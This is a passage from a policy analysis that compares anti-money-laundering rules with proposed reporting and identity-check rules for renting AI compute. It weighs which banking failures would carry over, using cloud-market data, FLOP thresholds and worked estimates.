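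| 8. Where several measures would meet the aim, choose the one that does least harm to access and civil liberties | Prefer records on request to routine reports if they work as well |

The first principle is easier to follow for compute, because there is no old reporting system to rebuild. The fifth is harder, since nobody yet knows what an extra dollar spent on compute checks achieves. The eighth is close to the necessity step of the proportionality test.

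The sixth may be the most useful, because ignoring it has been expensive in banking. FinCEN's 2022 budget was under $200 million. If American banks spend $5 billion to $10 billion a year on AML compliance, that is at least 25 to 50 times FinCEN's budget. Judge and Kashyap suspect that an extra dollar would achieve far more if the government spent it than if banks did. A government that writes a compute reporting rule will probably also be tempted to leave most of the cost to providers and spend too little on reading their reports.

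For the third principle, Judge and Kashyap borrow a way of comparing laundering channels by the amount of money they can carry, the risk of detection, simplicity, cost and speed. Cryptocurrency shows the danger of leaving a weak link alone. FinCEN made clear in 2013 that AML rules covered the industry, but it took few enforcement actions for years and did not reach its $3.4 billion settlement with the exchange Binance until November 2023.

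The same comparison works for restricted AI chips. A company can rent them through a front much faster than it can smuggle them, but a provider can cut off a tenant at any time, while smuggled chips keep working. Stricter checks on rented compute would make smuggling relatively more attractive, so a regulator would have to watch both.

### An exemption for providers that deter abuse

Under the 2024 draft cloud rule, the Commerce Department could exempt a provider from the customer identification programme if it found that the provider followed security best practices to deter abuse. The provider would do this through an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" (IaaS, infrastructure as a service, means rented computing). Joining a consortium that shared data in ways that protected privacy would count in the provider's favour.

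The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) argued that this exemption should be the normal route and identity checks the fallback. Like NSTAC, the institute, a think tank, expected hackers to get round identity checks by posing as Americans, and added that they might recruit real Americans as front men. It asked for changes to make the exemption usable:

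- Commerce should suspend the deadline for identity checks while a provider made a good-faith effort to qualify.
- It should publish the minimum elements of an acceptable programme.
- It should give a provider a fair chance to fix any faults before revoking an exemption.

Otherwise, a cautious provider would simply collect identities, because that was the safer way to comply.

The institute's consortium design addresses hackers who rent a server, use it briefly and abandon it before anyone investigates. If a hacker does this at four providers in a month, each provider sees one short, unremarkable account, and they could recognise the pattern only by combining their data. Kelly and Saade's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* recommends federated learning, in which each firm trains a shared detection model on its own data and passes on what the model has learned but not the customer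 records.

Kelly and Saade propose a consortium that would begin with American cloud providers of all sizes, later add reputable foreign ones, and then bring in prominent cybersecurity firms. They advise against making government agencies standing members. The consortium would first plan, then develop its tools, and later run them permanently. Providers would monitor each account for as long as it was open, instead of relying on one check at sign-up.

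For ordinary cloud accounts, this design may well pass the necessity step, since it might catch more hackers while collecting less personal information. It is untested, because the draft never became final. Kelly and Saade developed it during a year of discussions with cloud providers, which would rather avoid identity checks. The exemption also shares a weakness with FinCEN's definition of effectiveness, because it would depend on a provider's practices and not on how many abusive accounts the provider caught. Commerce could have set a tougher standard by opening test accounts that behaved like a hacker's and measuring how quickly providers shut them down.

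The exemption fits large AI customers less well. A detection model needs many examples of abuse, and there may be only a few hundred such customers, with almost no known cases of misuse. Training a dangerous model might also use chips in much the same way as training a harmless one. A provider would learn more about these customers by asking who is paying and what the compute is for.

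## Where the comparison between payments and compute holds and where it fails

A compute rule will repeat a failure of AML rules only if the cause of that failure in banking is also present when firms rent out AI chips. Some causes are absent, mainly because few firms and customers are involved. Others are worse, because training a model is legal and the harm officials fear most may never have happened before.

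### How concentrated the business is

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. FinCEN, by contrast, can send its requests about suspects to nearly 14,000 financial institutions. Much of the cost and uneven quality of bank checks comes from imposing the same duty on so many firms, and a rule for large compute providers would mostly avoid this problem. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of chips to a group labelled "Other" and leaves out chips smuggled to China. A customer could avoid checks more easily by using those chips than by using Microsoft's.

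Few developers train the largest models. Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models from mid-2025 or earlier that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from 12 developers, five of them based outside the United States. Only two of the models had an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, though more have probably passed that level since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, but one company can train several. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that about five to eight companies fall under SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. That estimate is only a rough guide, because Brookings also wrote that no model had reached the threshold, which Epoch AI's data contradict.

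AI compute as a whole has far more customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI division together used the equivalent of about 6 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in operation at perhaps 16 million, so these five probably used less than half. Smaller developers, recommender systems and companies running freely downloadable models probably used much of the rest.

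According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, while the other three mostly rely on their own or their parent companies' chips. Identity checks on the largest cloud customers would therefore mainly confirm what providers already know, that those customers are OpenAI and Anthropic. Banks learn something from even a basic check because they know nothing about most people who open accounts, whereas a compute provider would learn something only when an unfamiliar company asked for an unusually large cluster.

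Concentration also gives compute providers a conflict of interest that few banks have on the same scale. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI, now part of SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity. A provider that cut off a customer of that size would lose a large part of its income, whereas a bank loses little by dropping a suspicious car dealer. Anthropic and xAI also compete in building AI, which gives a provider in xAI's position a motive to report too much as well as too little.

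### What a provider can see and stop

A bank sees who paid whom and how much, but a payment for cocaine can look just like a payment for building materials. A compute provider has a similar problem. Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably work out whether a customer is training a model or running one, but not what data the customer is using or whether they have tested the model for dangerous abilities. Finding that out would require access to the customer's code and data, or new technology that lets customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

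The amount of compute a provider measures is more informative than the amount of money a bank measures. A $60,000 cash deposit is hardly more likely to interest an investigator than a $15,000 one, whereas a model trained with ten times the compute is usually more capable, at least among models of the same age. But providers measure all the compute a customer uses, and training the final model accounts for only part of it. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments.

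This matters for any scheme that adds up a customer's FLOP. If OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents each performed 10^15 operations per second at peak, and ran at 40 percent of peak:

1.7 million × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.8 × 10^20 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (6.8 × 10^20) ≈ 147,000 seconds, or 41 hours

OpenAI would pass a threshold of 10^26 FLOP roughly every two days, even if it trained nothing and only answered questions from the public. A compute provider can measure the total accurately, but a threshold meant for training runs works only if the provider can also separate training from other uses.

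Large training runs take weeks or months, so a compute provider can stop a customer midway. Banks can rarely do this, because a transfer is usually complete before they report it. A provider that discovers a false identity on day 30 of a 90-day run, for example, can prevent two thirds of the computation.

Reports on compute can be timelier than bank reports, but this advantage is easily lost. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a customer who loses access might continue elsewhere. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, and cutting off the original customer does not stop others from running copies. If an official takes four months to read a report on a three-month run, the run will have ended by then, and the report will be no timelier than one from a bank.

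### A legal activity, capable opponents and rare harm

The comparison with banking fits export enforcement considerably better than it fits AI safety. Money laundering is a crime with a legal definition, but training a large model is generally legal, so a provider looking for dangerous AI projects has no offence to compare the customer's behaviour with. For export controls, whether a customer's ultimate parent is based in China is a question of fact, though it may be hard to answer.

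The people trying to evade the checks are also different. Many launderers are ordinary criminals who have limited money and dislike paperwork. Anyone who can afford a training run costing tens of millions of dollars can also afford a real office, a respectable director and good lawyers, and a foreign state can afford much more. NSTAC warned that state hackers are the best at passing for ordinary customers. The warning probably applies to large compute purchases too, although closer scrutiny of each customer would make it harder to keep up the disguise.

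A refused customer may also have alternatives. Huawei makes its own AI chips, and some people smuggle American ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January 2026. Refusing compute to someone who wants a very capable model may therefore delay them only by months. Refusal would matter more if they wanted to train a model that no responsible developer would release.

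Missed offenders also matter more when each could do enormous harm. If banks stopped one launderer in ten, they would still prevent some crime. If three dangerous customers approached compute providers in a decade and each had a 70 percent chance of being caught, the chance of catching all three would be about 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The check would still greatly reduce the danger. However, providers would have almost no past cases to learn from, whereas banks have thousands.

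### The case for visibility

Defenders of compute oversight can accept most of the criticism of AML rules and still want reports on the largest training runs. The reporting rules they favor would require checks on few customers, use billing records that providers already keep, and involve no attempt to confiscate anything. Defenders want governments to know who is training the largest models, and with how much compute, early enough to ask questions. On this view, the interception rate is the wrong standard for judging the rules.

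Developers are disclosing less to the public, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so compute reporting could add information. How much it could add varies by developer. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, while its range for SpaceX's AI division is much narrower, at 551,000 to 700,000. A report from Google could replace the DeepMind range with a single figure, but Google and DeepMind belong to the same parent company, so the figure would not come from an independent source.

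Egan and Heim also argue that a reporting duty could make a harsher rule unnecessary. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to American cloud services, partly because it would push customers towards Chinese providers. If the government knew how much compute each Chinese customer was using, it could restrict only the worrying ones. The November 2026 rule instead requires a licence for any company based in China that wants more than a set amount of computing power.

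### The case against it

Critics reply that visibility helps only if officials know what to look for. A company that rents 20,000 chips might be developing a weapon or a better translation service, and there is no agreed standard for when officials should intervene. Heim and colleagues themselves say that finding measurable signs of actual threats is an unsolved problem. Critics also expect the most dangerous customers, especially those backed by determined states, to evade the checks, leaving lawful customers to bear most of the burden.

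Compute also lacks a baseline for judging a rule, whereas there are estimates of criminal proceeds, though poor ones. BIS did not quantify the remote computing at issue when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Without a figure for how much computing power Chinese companies were renting before the rule, nobody will be able to say how much that amount fell.

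The critics' best objection is that the targets are vague, and defenders have not answered it for AI safety. The objection that determined states could evade a rule is weaker, because the rule can be useful even if a few do, and many possible offenders have money but no intelligence service to help them. Officials could fix the missing baseline by using providers' billing records, which could show how much chip time each foreign customer used in earlier years, at least where providers know who those customers were.

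### How AML duties spread

Critics also predict that a narrow compute rule will broaden over time, and their main evidence is banking. FATF set out to fight drug money. According to I-AML's *FATF REPORT 2025* (2025), it broadened its standards well beyond drugs in 1996. It took on terrorist financing in 2001. FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), an anniversary history, records two further extensions, to the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012 and later to virtual assets. FATF began with 16 members and a temporary mandate. By 2019 its network covered 205 countries and jurisdictions, and the mandate had no end date.

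The American duties spread to new trades as well as new purposes. They covered car dealers and people who handle property sales, and later money services businesses, which had to register with the government, according to FinCEN. Penalties also grew, from a $1,000 fine and a year in prison under the original Bank Secrecy Act to fines of up to $1 million under the Patriot Act, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Casting a Wide Net*. Prosecutors also used the Bank Secrecy Act in cases far from drugs or terrorism, including that of Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House. The Center found nothing in this history to show where the expansion should stop.

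The duties spread partly because criminals who found banks harder to use turned to other businesses, so each new rule created a reason for the next. Private firms also bore most of the cost, so governments could add duties without spending much themselves. Both conditions exist for compute. BIS says the November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting round earlier chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Private firms will again do most of the checking.

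Still, the expansion of anti-money-laundering reporting does not show that such regimes usually expand, and critics chose banking as a precedent partly because its rules had expanded. So far, proposals to regulate compute have failed at least as often as they have grown. Morrison Foerster describes American chip controls as expanding since October 2022 "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled some models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it but added the controls on remote access. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and Commerce never finished its cloud rule.

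### Pressures on a compute rule

A fixed training compute threshold covers more models over time, even if no one changes it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about two publicly available models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, and its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81. Epoch AI expects more than 200 notable models above that level by 2030, though its scenarios range from 61 to 528.

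As training gets cheaper, regulators face more pressure to lower the threshold. The added burden might be modest at first. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, moving from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, from 81 to 165. A regulator that kept lowering the threshold as algorithms improved would cover many more.

The growing use of compute to run models could widen a rule further. Egan and Heim limited their scheme to development but noted that overseeing compute used to run models "might also be a future policy tool". If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP a year covered all uses, about 8,000 H100s running all year at 40 percent of peak would reach it. Some 10 million H100-equivalents are in use outside the five largest developers, so at most about 1,250 other customers could reach the threshold. That is far fewer customers than a bank has,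 but the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and the maximum would rise as the stock grows.

Pressure to use the reports for new purposes may be harder to resist than pressure to cover more customers. Heim and colleagues already suggest using providers' records to study the environmental impact of AI, and Egan and Heim describe customer checks as a "flexible foundation" for later rules. Once providers have built a reporting system, adding another question takes little work, and leaving it out may seem wasteful.

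Other pressures work in the opposite direction. OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole, so the largest customers may come to account for more of the market. SB 53 also requires a California agency to review its definitions every year and recommend updates. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects this review with the risk of scope creep, but a yearly review can narrow a law as well as widen it if legislators act on the recommendations. The $10,000 cash threshold had no such review and has lasted more than fifty years. A fixed compute threshold will therefore very probably cover more customers over time, but whether reporting spreads to new purposes depends on political choices that no one can predict from the history of banking.

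### What would count as success

The number of violations found is the obvious measure, but it has the same flaw as counts of suspicion reports: it rises both when checks improve and when more people break the rules. Test customers could help to tell these apart. If providers catch 70 percent of invented front companies and find seven real ones in a year:

estimated attempts = violations found ÷ catch rate = 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10

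Three real fronts would then have got through. If the 70 percent came from only 20 tests, there could have been about 8 to 14 attempts. Real offenders may also hide better than testers, so the number missed could be higher. Even so, this would be a better estimate than any banking regulator has of the launderers that banks miss.

A regulator could also measure how many warnings it acted on, and how quickly. For example, it might receive 30 reports in a year and question 12 customers, nine of them within a week. These numbers would not show that anyone was safer, and judging a regime by them alone would repeat FATF's mistake of calling activities outcomes. But they would reveal failure if officials routinely asked their first question after the training run had finished, because the reports could not then be giving timely warning.

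A regulator could test its visibility by checking, each time a developer released a model above the threshold, whether it had known about the training run beforehand. If it had known about 18 of 20 runs, its coverage would be 90 percent. This count would leave out secret models, which may matter most, but a regime that missed well-known models would be unlikely to find secret ones.

Researchers can partly estimate in advance whether a rule makes evasion more expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that the hardware needed to evade a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost more than a hundred times as much as for 10^25. Once a rule was in force, regulators could track the premium customers paid for smuggled chips, or for compute from sellers who didn't vet them. That premium would be the equivalent of a launderer's fee. No one has measured that fee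 well, though doing so might have settled much of the argument about deterrence. A high premium would deter a small company more than a state.

No measure of this kind shows whether a rule prevents disasters. If a rule cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of a decade without one would rise from 82 to 90 percent. That would be a large benefit, but a disaster-free decade would be likely even without the rule. Regulators can find out whether a compute regime detects what it is supposed to detect, but they have to infer from other evidence whether detection makes a disaster less likely.

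### Which failures would carry over

In the table, "confidence" means confidence in the answer in the third column. The answers assume a rule that covers only the largest compute customers. Checks on every cloud account would share more of banking's problems.

| AML failure | Its cause in banking | Does compute share the cause? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks miss front companies | Papers show who a customer is, not whom they act for | Yes, though providers can spend longer on each customer | High |
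| The threshold covers more and more activity | The law fixes a number while the economy changes | Yes, and much faster | High |
| Customers split their activity | Cash costs almost nothing to split | Partly; splitting a large training run is expensive | Medium |
| Firms file too many weak reports | Vague triggers, and penalties only for failing to report | Only if the trigger is vague | Medium |
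| False alarms overwhelm reviewers | Offenders are rare among millions of customers | Offenders may be just as rare, but there are few customers to review | High |
| Few reports lead to action | Firms must write reports, but the state need not pay enough people to read them | Yes, unless the government hires specialists first | Medium |
| Offenders move elsewhere | Cash, informal brokers and less regulated businesses | Yes, through smuggled chips, foreign providers and downloadable models | Medium |
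| Compliance is expensive | Thousands of firms check and monitor every customer | No | High |
| Lawful customers lose service | Checks and possible fines cost more than a customer earns | Fines yes, the cost of checks mostly no | Medium; no data yet |
| Reports expose private lives | Payments reveal beliefs, health and relationships | No for chip-hours, yes for owners' personal details | High |
| Duties spread to new trades and purposes | Evasion moves, and private firms bear the cost | Yes, but several compute rules have been blocked or withdrawn | Low |
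| Nobody can show an effect on the final harm | Offenders hide, aims multiply and almost every country has the rules | Yes, and the rarity of disasters makes it worse | High |
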